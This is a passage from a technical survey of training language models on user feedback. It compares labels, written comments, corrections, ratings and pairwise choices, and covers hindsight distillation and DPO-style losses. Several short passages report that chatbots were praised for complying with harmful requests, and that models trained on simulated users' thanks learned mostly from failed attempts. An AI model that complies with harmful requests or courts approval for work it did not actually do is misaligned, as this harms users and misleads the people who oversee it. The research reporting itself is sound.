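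Jeong and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and the other losses wouldn't obviously do better. DPO trains mainly on what the user changed, so if the user added an unsupported test result, the model learns directly to make up a result rather than leave the result out. A cost model would learn that drafts without test results need more editing. The developer would have to undo the edit or add the location to the prompt before training on the example where the user asked about the boiling point "here" and changed "100" to "95".

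## Does a written comment add anything to a label?

A fail mark on the Denver answer doesn't show what was wrong with it, but a comment such as "that's the sea-level figure" does. Some feedback forms ask for a reason after a thumbs-down, and people often give one unprompted in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 real conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. But none of the losses described so far can take a written comment as input, so the developer first has to convert it into a form they can use.

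### Sorting the complaints

Developers usually have a language model find the comments in their logs, but this is difficult. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on fully annotated conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a list of nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a factual error, too little detail or the wrong style. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

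The mix of complaints depends on the product. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,249 reactions to a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. In 66% of them, the user supplied a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from the context. Another 24% were rejections without a stated reason, including cases where the user left without buying. In only 8%, the user pointed out that the assistant had ignored an earlier request.

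Many complaints shouldn't change how a model answers everyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to check each negative comment in a set of real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to every user with the same question. The rest applied only to the person who made them, although some may have contained nothing to act on. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 classifications.

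One message can contain both kinds. Suppose the Denver user replies, "It's 95, and give me Fahrenheit too. Also, write me a poem." *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits such messages into parts and compares each with the original request. The correct temperature is a "Fix", because every valid answer needs it. Fahrenheit is a "Spec", an optional refinement, though it would be a Fix if the original request had asked for it. The poem request is "Null", because it gives no information about the Denver answer. Fixes change the model's default behavior, while Specs train a separate component that checks whether a draft answer needs a refinement.

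Praise also needs sorting, since Liu and colleagues found that users in one dataset often praised a chatbot for going along with harmful requests. A comment also can't contain information that the user doesn't have. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed happy with. In one test, the simulated users couldn't see whether the model had done the task, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that they had thanked it for.

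### From a comment to a better answer

The simplest way to use a complaint is to have a model answer the request again. Shi and colleagues did this with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. GPT-4 summarized what each complaint implied about the user's preferences, then answered the original request with that summary in its instructions. The new answer became the chosen response, and the original became the rejected one. In another version, the model being trained wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without. Because some users want harmful things, they added an instruction that the response should be safe.

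This produced 20,281 preference pairs. The researchers trained three small models on them, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to a fixed set of questions, Phi 3's length-corrected win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training on the same number of prompts from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 writing and judging the responses, gave 32.5%. For Qwen 2, the UltraFeedback version did slightly better, at 40.6% against 39.4%.

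These results don't show that the comments helped. The two datasets contain different prompts, and GPT-4 would probably have improved on many of the old ChatGPT answers without seeing a comment. To find out what the comments add, a developer needs to have the same model rewrite the same answers without them.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a similar method in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrites answers using the user's follow-up. For mathematics, the users are simulated and, as real users often do, point to the mistake without giving the right answer.

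### Training on hindsight

A developer can also skip the rewriting. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can often identify what to change after reading the complaint. They train it to make those changes without seeing the complaint.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's response and o the user's next message. The developer puts o into the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and computes the probability of each token of the original response again. No new text is necessary. The training signal for token i is

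$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training lowers the probability of tokens that the comment makes less likely, which have a negative A_i, and raises the probability of tokens that it makes more likely.

In the Denver example, the model gives "100" a probability of 0.6 and "95" a probability of 0.2. Suppose adding "that's the sea-level figure" to the prompt changes these to 0.1 and 0.7. The signal for "100" is then log(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79. If the comment doesn't change the probabilities of the opening words or of "°C.", their signals are 0. Training on these signals would lower the probability of the one wrong token, rather than of the whole sentence as a fail label would.

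Strictly, the aim is to match the two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means the developer treats the hindsight distribution as a fixed target during each update. At the position of the number, the divergence is 0.82, and it reaches zero when the model gives "95" a probability of 0.7 without seeing the comment. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an approximation that takes less compute because it scores only the tokens in the response. It lowers the probability of "100", which raises the probability of "95" along with that of every other number, so some of the information in the comment is lost.

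The signal looks sensible in the paper's examples. When a user asks for an email in a more formal tone, the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" get large negative values. When the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the values are close to zero throughout.

They also offer a proof that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's hidden reward, apart from a normalizing term. The proof assumes that the model treats the comment as evidence about which response came before it. Taken literally, this assumption implies that a complaint would make the bad response more likely, when the method needs to make it less likely. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

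For those, the researchers trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing feedback, then on a random sample of the same size:

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Arena-Hard, technical | Arena-Hard, creative | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no further training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
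| Qwen3 8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, no further training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest is the smaller model's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that model got worse at technical questions. Two Olmo 3 models gained less than two points on every test. Fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on the logged answers themselves lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from imitating ChatGPT. Qwen3 8B gained 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, the tests that matter most here because their scores don't depend on an AI judge's preferences.

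The method adapts to one person much faster. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, Qwen3 4B's answers beat the untrained model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But another Qwen model played both the user and the judge, and it judged only style. A model that adapts this readily is also easy to steer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that nothing in the method separates helpful comments from manipulative ones.

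Zhang and colleagues used a version of this on the JD.com logs, adding the type of complaint and a short explanation of it to the hindsight prompt. According to an AI judge, the assistant's new answers resolved 60% of test complaints, up from 54%. Nearly all of the clear improvement was on complaints about requirements the assistant could have inferred, where the rate rose from 46% to 53%. The rate stayed at 52% for complaints about ignored instructions, though there were only 65 of these.

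The form of the comment also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with the same kind of signal, but an AI critic wrote the comments. Average accuracy reached 35.8% when the critic repeated the model's correct steps and changed only the wrong ones, 30.6% when the prompt contained a complete reference solution, and 19.7% with reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong marks. The reference solution used different wording and a different route, so the signal penalized almost every token, even in correct answers. Small edits make informative preference pairs for much the same reason. The test had only 30 problems, and each score came from the method's best saved model, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

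### A test that found little benefit

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that the WildFeedback experiments lacked. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each of a set of requests that had led to a complaint, one based on the request alone and the other based also on the original answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers to the 80 short questions in MT-Bench, which were written by people, and to 500 longer and harder questions from real users in WildBench.

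| Source of the conversations, and model | MT-Bench, without comments | MT-Bench, with comments | WildBench, without comments | WildBench, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The comments helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench, by as much as 20 points. Reducing each comment to a positive or negative label for KTO didn't work well either. With the LMSYS data, it left Vicuna's MT-Bench score at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. But the other runs also had the benefit of GPT-4o-mini's writing, so this isn't a fair comparison of comments and labels.

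Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training a model to infer unstated preferences makes it follow such requests less closely. The finding that half of comments are personal supports this. If one user's complaint leads to a vegan version of a pasta recipe, the training example pairs a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe, and the model learns to add a condition that the request didn't include. Corrections that rely on facts missing from the prompt cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out personal comments, and their detector's errors would have added more noise.

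### A test that found a large benefit

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the comments are useful and the evaluation is at fault. They measured whether a comment helps a model fix the answer it refers to, first with planted errors and then with real complaints, but they didn't train a model.

Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors in OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics. It made four faulty versions of each answer, each with one error of a different type, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. It also wrote short comments in the style of an impatient user. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3 8B) then revised the faulty answers with or without a comment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error. The table gives the percentage of errors fixed. The two middle rows come from 400 examples, not the full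 2,000.

| What the comment told the model | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no comment) | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem was | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model's first and last rows.) A fail label gives a model about as much information as the second row does, so a comment that explained the fix raised the small model's score by about 21 points more than a label would, and the large model's by about 6.

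The real complaints came from 1,000 public conversations, after the filter had removed the personal ones. With the comment, the large model fixed 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without it. The small model fixed 53%, compared with 26%.

These figures are much less certain. When people checked a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.24 means agreeing in 62% of cases. The measure of whether an answer was fixed also favors revisions made with the comment, because an answer counts as fixed if it does what the commenter wanted. For a planted error, that makes the answer right, but a real user may be mistaken, and an answer that adopts the user's mistake would still count as fixed.

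### Why AI judges miss the fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions directly, without showing it the comment. In the real conversations, Gemini preferred the large model's revision made without the comment 55% of the time and the one made with it 33%. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, Gemini picked that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

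Some of those apparent mistakes may instead be errors in measuring whether an answer was fixed. The planted errors give firmer evidence. On these, the judge chose the large model's fixed answer only 54.6% of the time. Yet in at least 96% of cases, it had preferred o3's original answer to a copy that differed only in the planted error. Revisions made without a comment changed more of the style, and the judge seems to have favored that polish while missing the error.

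Judges also did worse on errors that a model couldn't fix without a comment. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix itself without a comment, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed a comment to fix. A comment is most useful when it tells the model something it would have missed, but an AI judge is also less likely to notice the improvement in those cases.

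Other experiments show the same pattern. Shi and colleagues wrote answers to suit a user's preferences, but GPT-4 often failed to favor them until it was given those preferences as a checklist. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a reward model preferred the answer written with the comment 19% of the time when it couldn't see the comment and 48% when it could. But a judge that sees the comment may reward an answer for following it even when the comment is wrong or just a personal preference.

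Judge bias doesn't fully explain the poor WildBench results, either. GPT-4 also judged MT-Bench, where training with comments usually helped, and both benchmarks use new questions, so the judge had no earlier complaint to overlook. A comment may help repair one answer and still make a poor training example for the next user.

To settle this, someone would have to train the same model on the same requests in four ways: using labels alone, using answers rewritten without the comments, using answers rewritten with the comments, and using comments shuffled between conversations as a control. They would need to run the experiment with and without the personal comments. The test should use new questions with checkable answers, or human experts who don't know which model wrote each answer. Testing open-ended answers this way would be expensive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small human comparison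 and found that people struggled to judge the answers too, because the answers were so long and the subjects so varied.

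## Which kind of feedback teaches the most for the effort?

A thumbs-down takes one click, while rewriting an answer can take minutes. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much a model learns per minute of a person's time. Researchers have mostly measured time and learning in separate experiments, so anyone choosing between kinds of feedback has to combine their results.

### How long people take

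*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports annotation times for image captions and cites times for art from an earlier study. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), experienced annotators worked on summaries. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) covers judgements of conversations, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) covers long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

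| Material | What people did | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Rated one item | 27 |
| Art | Compared items | 10 |
| Image captions | Rated one caption | about 10 (comparing was not significantly faster) |
| Summaries | Chose between two | 61.5 |
| Summaries | Wrote feedback | 182.5 |
| Summaries | Wrote an ideal summary | 195.5 |
| Conversations | Made one categorical judgement | 56–57 |
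| Conversations | Explained the judgement aloud | 275–309 |
| Long answers | Chose between two | 419 |
| Long answers | Chose, and marked passages in both | 455 |

Reading seems to take up much of this time. People who marked passages in the long answers needed only 9% longer than people who just chose between the answers, because both groups had to read both answers carefully. The researchers made a synthetic preference pair from each passage that someone disliked. That gave 10.4 pairs per comparison instead of one, or a pair for every 44 seconds of work. Ten pairs from one person about one question overlap a lot, though, so they probably don't teach ten times as much as one pair.

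Unlike paid annotators, users of a public platform have already read the answer because they wanted it, so labeling it takes little more than a click. A comparison takes more effort because they also have to read a second answer they didn't ask for. Changing "100" to "95" in the Denver answer takes a few seconds for someone who knows the right number, but anyone else would have to look it up. None of these experiments timed such a small correction. The annotators took about as long to write one ideal summary as to make three comparisons, but they wrote the summaries from scratch.

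### Is comparing easier and more reliable than scoring?

Researchers often say that comparisons are easier to make and more reliable. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), for example, gives this as the reason comparisons are so widely used. The evidence from people supports the claim about ease better than the claim about reliability.

The art and caption times suggest that comparing saves time mainly when rating takes a lot of thought. Participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* found comparing more natural and less ambiguous than rating, even though it was hardly any faster.

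Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliably people judge machine translations. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from one to five, and 14 others chose between the same translations in pairs. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. On repeated items, the choosers were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than the raters were (0.40), but with so few participants the gap could be due to chance. The choosers found their task only slightly easier than the raters did, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale.

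Ratings, unlike choices, can also be adjusted for how strict each rater is. When Kreutzer and colleagues did this by standardizing each person's ratings, agreement among raters rose to 0.28, and a reward model trained on the standardized ratings tracked translation quality better than one trained on the choices. A platform can standardize ratings only for users who rate many answers.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that error falls at the same rate for ratings and choices as judgements accumulate, even though a choice provides at most one bit. If n judgements with noise σ cover d items, one natural measure of squared error is proportional to σ²d/n for both formats, with different constants. More data therefore doesn't give either format a growing advantage. The better format depends on how noisy each judgement is and how many judgements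 the budget allows. At the art task's times, people could make 2.7 comparisons for every rating, so if the noise and constants were equal, comparisons would give a squared error 2.7 times smaller. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) recommends collecting a small sample of each and measuring the noise before choosing.

The theorem requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other. Chatbot data usually lacks one because users normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons alone then can't place answers to different prompts on a common scale. Ratings and labels can, as long as people apply the same standard to different prompts.

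### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, Alpaca 7B. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from one to seven, and 13 others chose the better of two or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices and compared the results:

| | Share of pairs |
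|---|---|
| Ratings and choices gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but choosers picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings picked a winner, but choosers called it equal | 17.5% |
| Ratings and choices picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the roughly 60% disagreement the paper reports comes from ties. When ratings and pairwise choices both produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. That is still poor, and the overall match of 40.6% is not far above the 33% that unrelated answers with the same totals would produce. But different people did the rating and the choosing, so some of the disagreement is between people rather than formats. When a fourth person judged pairs that three others had already judged, agreement was only 63%, even with half credit for ties.

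Bansal and colleagues also found that the test format can affect which model looks better. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the choice-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5.0. A platform that both trains on choices and measures success by choices may overestimate its gains.

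In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people per prompt rate two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90, a far closer match than Bansal and colleagues' results would suggest. One likely reason is that each person chose right after rating both responses. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the choices did add information.

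Filtering raised the weighted kappa for this dataset's preferences from 0.489 to 0.878, so the final figure being higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings is only weak evidence in favor of choosing over rating. The team had dropped outlying votes, the 10% of tasks where votes were too far apart, and another 22% where the average preference rounded to zero.

They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of data. One of their losses multiplies the ordinary reward-model loss by the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

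$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -\,m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

This has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. The alternative in the table subtracts m from the difference between the two responses' scores, like the offset in Amini and colleagues' version of DPO. The table's results are for RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs that tests whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score.

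| Training data | Strength ignored | Strength subtracted as a margin | Loss multiplied by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Training on the helpfulness ratings alone gave a score of 93.0. Adding pairwise preferences improved it only when the loss was multiplied by the strength of each preference, and the gain was 0.7 points, which is small for a second round of annotation. But when annotators have already read both responses, asking for a preference as well as ratings takes little extra time.

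Asking for reasons didn't help in the same experiment. Annotators had written justifications for their choices, and a model trained to write one before naming the winner scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model trained only to name the winner. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, explaining a judgement took people about five times as long as making it, so reasons would have to add a lot to justify the extra time for this purpose. Structured reasons or a larger dataset might give a different result.

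These results don't transfer to AI judges, which behave too differently from people. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings tied in 57% of pairs, against 41% for people. Its ratings matched its choices in 42% of pairs, about as often as people's did, but the two pointed to opposite winners in only 9%. GPT-4's ratings and choices matched in 50%. Order also affects AI judges more. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and they cite earlier work that puts the bias of AI judges at 25 to 75%. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the answer changed, so a comparison by an AI judge takes two queries, while a rating takes one.

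### What conversion loses

Most training methods accept one kind of record, so developers often convert the others.

| Conversion | What it loses | What it may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to pair: the edited text becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one | The fact that a person wrote the chosen text | The edit is an improvement, and the prompt contains enough information to produce it |
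| Pair to two labels: the chosen response becomes good and the rejected one fail | The link between the two responses, which cancels the difficulty of the prompt | The chosen response is acceptable and the rejected one isn't |
| Ratings to pair: the higher-rated response becomes the chosen one | Ties, the size of the gap, and whether either response was good | Raters used the scale in the same way and would make the same choice side by side |
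| Labels to pair: a good response becomes the chosen one and a failed response to the same prompt the rejected one | Every prompt whose responses all got the same label | Both users applied the same standard |

Suppose the model gives two wrong answers to the Denver question. Answer A is still "In Denver, water boils at 100 °C." Answer C is "About 97 °C, because air pressure is lower at Denver's altitude." A user chooses C because it is closer to the correct temperature and gives a reason. This record is correct as a preference pair, but converting it to labels marks C as "good" even though it is wrong.

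The effect on training depends on how far the model has moved. Suppose other feedback has already made both answers less likely, and the implicit rewards are −1 for C and −3 for A. The margin is 2, so DPO trains only weakly on the pair, with a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12. The binary classifier loss, with a reference point of 0, pushes C back up with a weight of σ(1) = 0.73. If the user had marked C as fail, the same loss would push it down with a weight of 0.27. The conversion therefore pushes a wrong answer up instead of down, with almost three times the weight.

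KTO did well in tests that split pairs this way, so the error doesn't ruin training when most chosen responses are good. It matters most on the prompts where the model usually fails. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose "neither response is valid" and excluded those votes from the preference data. A platform could also turn each such vote into two fail labels.

Converting ratings to pairs discards many pairs as ties. With Bansal and colleagues' ratings, 41% of the pairs would be ties, compared with 31% for direct choices. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that reward models trained on pairs derived from ratings were weaker than hoped. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. The kind of question probably matters too. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*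 (2020) compared converted ratings with direct choices in six crowdsourced tasks. The evidence of a difference was strongest in the more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines, although the amount of data also varied between tasks.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made the broadest direct comparison, but with simulated robots and vehicles instead of text. They used ten control tasks whose true reward was known, and generated six kinds of feedback from that reward or from expert policies:

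- ratings from one to ten
- comparisons between two stretches of behavior
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, where an expert policy did better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

For each kind of feedback, they trained reward models on 10,000 items, then trained new agents to maximize the learned reward. Each result is the average of five runs.

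No kind of feedback did best on every task. The two kinds based on groups of situations generally did best, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task. On every task, at least one other kind matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Adding errors to the feedback reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more than that of reward models trained on descriptions. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences.

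The reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than the others. Yet some agents trained with these models performed very well, including at controlling a simulated humanoid, where performance was near expert level. A developer who judges feedback only by the reward model's accuracy on held-out responses could therefore reject feedback that would have trained a good policy.

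These results are a reason not to assume that comparisons are best, but they don't show how the kinds of feedback would rank for training a chatbot. The experiment used the same number of items of each kind, so it didn't account for any extra effort a correction takes compared with a rating. It also didn't include the errors people make when they misread an answer or get bored. A description such as "answers like these are good" would also be hard to collect from ordinary users.

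### A proof that favors comparisons

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down a reward more than unlimited corrections do. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If Φ(y) lists the features of behavior y and w lists the weights, then each piece of feedback that prefers y⁺ to y⁻ rules out every w that violates

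$$w^{\top}\big(\Phi(y^{+}) - \Phi(y^{-})\big) \ge 0$$

Suppose the features of the Denver answers are whether the temperature is right and whether there is an explanation. Choosing B over A requires the weights on accuracy and explanation to sum to at least zero. Changing "100" to "95" requires the weight on accuracy to be at least zero. Each rules out a different half of the possible directions for w, and together they leave three-eighths. For example, the choice allows weights of −1 for accuracy and 2 for explanation, which would reward wrong answers, but the correction rules them out.

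A correction is a comparison between two behaviors that begin in the same state. Comparisons can involve any two behaviors, so they include every correction and rule out at least as much. They rule out more if at least one comparison between behaviors with different starting states provides information that the corrections don't already imply.

For text, the starting state is the prompt, so the proven advantage comes from comparing answers to different prompts, such as the Denver answer against one about baking bread. Chatbot interfaces rarely collect such comparisons. If both answers must respond to the same prompt, the possible comparisons are the same as the possible corrections, and the advantage disappears. Comparisons across prompts could still help a reward model learn weights that apply to every prompt, but adding the same bonus to every answer to one prompt wouldn't change the best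 policy.

The proof's other important assumption is that every answer is exact, so a single preference rules out all rewards inconsistent with it. If one user prefers A and another prefers B, the only rewards left are those that score A and B equally. Real users disagree far too often for this, so practical methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as evidence that can be wrong.

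The order was also different with small amounts of feedback. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues compared random sets of up to 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions most, followed by comparisons and then corrections. Each demonstration implies that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative. A rewritten chatbot answer would be as informative only if it were the best possible answer, and users often stop at one that is good enough.

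How much a comparison teaches also depends on which pair is shown. In a second test, where an agent had to avoid lava, randomly chosen comparisons taught less than emergency stops because the two paths in a pair rarely differed in whether they touched lava. Asking users to compare two nearly identical answers would waste their time for the same reason.

### Training on mixed feedback

A platform that collects labels, choices and corrections can keep a separate loss for each and add them with weights:

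$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{label}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_{\text{pair}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_{\text{sup}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$$

This avoids the false "good" in the Denver example, since each record keeps its original meaning. But equal weights don't give equal influence. At the start of training with beta at 0.1, DPO pushes on the log-probability of a corrected answer with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while supervised fine-tuning pushes 20 times as hard, with a strength of 1. The number of records also matters. If a platform has 100,000 labels and 1,000 corrections and averages each loss separately, every correction counts 100 times as much as a label before any weighting. The developer has to tune the weights on held-out data, and Misra and colleagues' experience with edits suggests that a bad choice can cancel most of the benefit.

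Another option is to train one reward model with several outputs. Wang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. Their model scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 scored by the model that predicted only helpfulness. Separate outputs let a developer see whether a response scores well for being correct or for being long, but someone has to decide how to combine them into one reward.

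The outputs can also share a single score s. Labels and choices then become two kinds of evidence about it:

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\big(s(x, y) - c\big), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(k\,[s(x, y_1) - s(x, y_2)]\big)$$

Here c is the standard an answer must meet to get a good label, and k reflects how reliably people choose the higher-scoring answer. With c at 0 and k at 1, if answer A scores −3 and answer C scores −2, C has a 73% chance of winning the comparison but only a 12% chance of a good label. The model can so represent a user who prefers C to A and still thinks C is bad. Corrections can have their own k, because people presumably prefer their own edit to the original more reliably than they choose the higher-scoring of two unfamiliar answers.

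Wang and colleagues' best reward model learned first from ratings and then from choices. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of their six kinds of feedback and averaged the predictions. One version gave less weight to models whose predictions were less certain. Combining the models this way matched the best single kind of feedback on one simulated running task but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task. Their preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds works better than combining all six.

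Converting all feedback to a common form is simplest for the training software, but it brings back the errors in the conversion table. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz and colleagues suggest a common record that avoids some of them. It stores which responses the feedback refers to, whether the person gave a score or an instruction, and details such as the time and a user identifier. The developer can convert a copy for each training method and keep the original. Their scheme also splits a judgement of several responses into separate judgements, assuming these are independent. That would be a mistake for a thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation, which may reflect only the last answer.

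One user's opinion can enter the data several times, whichever method a developer uses. Someone who marks the Denver answer as fail and then corrects it produces a label, a fine-tuning example and a preference pair, all from noticing one wrong number. If the developer counts these as three independent judgements, users who edit answers will have more influence than users who only click, and their mistakes will also have more influence.

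## Does feedback on one model's answers still help to train another?

Most answers in a public archive of feedback will eventually come from models that are no longer in use. A developer can still train on them with DPO, which only needs the probability that the new model gives to each stored text. But that probability may be very low. Suppose the new model's own answers to a question usually have log-probabilities of around −30, while an archived pair has −80 for the chosen answer and −85 for the rejected one. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 3 and lowers the rejected answer's by 2, the margin is 0.5 with beta at 0.1, the same as for the Denver pair. The chosen answer is now 20 times as likely, but at −77 the model will still almost never write it. Users benefit only if the same parameter changes also improve the answers that the model does write.

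Feedback on one model's answers doesn't always help to train another. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a model on Anthropic's dialogues with human preference labels. As the model moved away from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting which of two stored answers people had preferred, even for pairs it hadn't trained on. But its own answers beat the reference model's more often at first, and then less often. A platform that tested its model only on held-out votes would have missed this decline.

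### Both answers can become less likely

As the Denver pair showed, DPO can lower its loss while both answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

It can happen because a model's scores for different words are linked. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and each possible next token as another list, then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Suppose each list has just one number, which for tokens measures how negative the word is: 4 for "Never", 3 for "No" and −3 for "Yes". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Since "Never" has the larger number, the model can widen the gap by lowering the number for the text. If it falls by 0.5, the results are:

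| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.600 | −1.5 | 0.127 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.200 | −2.0 | 0.026 |
| Yes | 0.200 | +1.5 | 0.848 |

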